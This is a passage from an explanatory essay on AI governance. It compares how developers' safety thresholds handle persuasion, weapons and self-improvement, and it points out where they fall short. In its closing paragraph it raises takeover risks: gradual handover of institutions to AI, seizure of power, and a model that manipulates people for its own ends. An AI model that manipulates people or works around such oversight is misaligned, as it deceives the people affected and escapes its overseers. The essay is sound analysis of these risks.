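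The law could reduce that pressure by imposing the same safeguards on everyone. Enforcing them would require a powerful authority, which could itself seize control. Scher and colleagues expect power to be concentrated without an agreement too, with perhaps one to ten people controlling the first superintelligence.

### What developers promise

The leading developers promise much less than any of these guarantees. They publish thresholds of AI ability at which they say they will apply stronger safeguards.

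In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, with a threshold for models that people could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. By contrast, OpenAI had removed persuasion from the categories tracked under its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It continued to track biological and chemical weapons, hacking and AI self-improvement, and said it would address persuasion through other policies, such as restrictions on political campaigning.

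Anthropic has thresholds for its models' ability to help with chemical and biological weapons. Its "System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5" (June 2026) reported that Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards, but had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons. A threshold protects people only if the developer acts on it. Semafor's "Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development" (February 2026) reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards.

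In September 2026, OpenAI called for safety cases, which require a developer to show that its model is safe. This comes closer to a guarantee than a threshold, which requires action once tests show that a model is dangerous. How much protection a safety case gives depends on who judges the developer's argument and which dangers it must address.

None of these thresholds covers slow changes to culture, the gradual transfer of institutions to AI systems, or a seizure of power by people whose AI obeys them. They also don't cover molecular manufacturing unless it produces a chemical or biological weapon, although a threshold for AI self-improvement might apply to the system that would invent it. Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold covers misuse by people, so a model that manipulated people for its own ends would need a separate test. Developers also apply thresholds to one model at a time,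 but a country could hand most of its decisions to many models that are each below every threshold.
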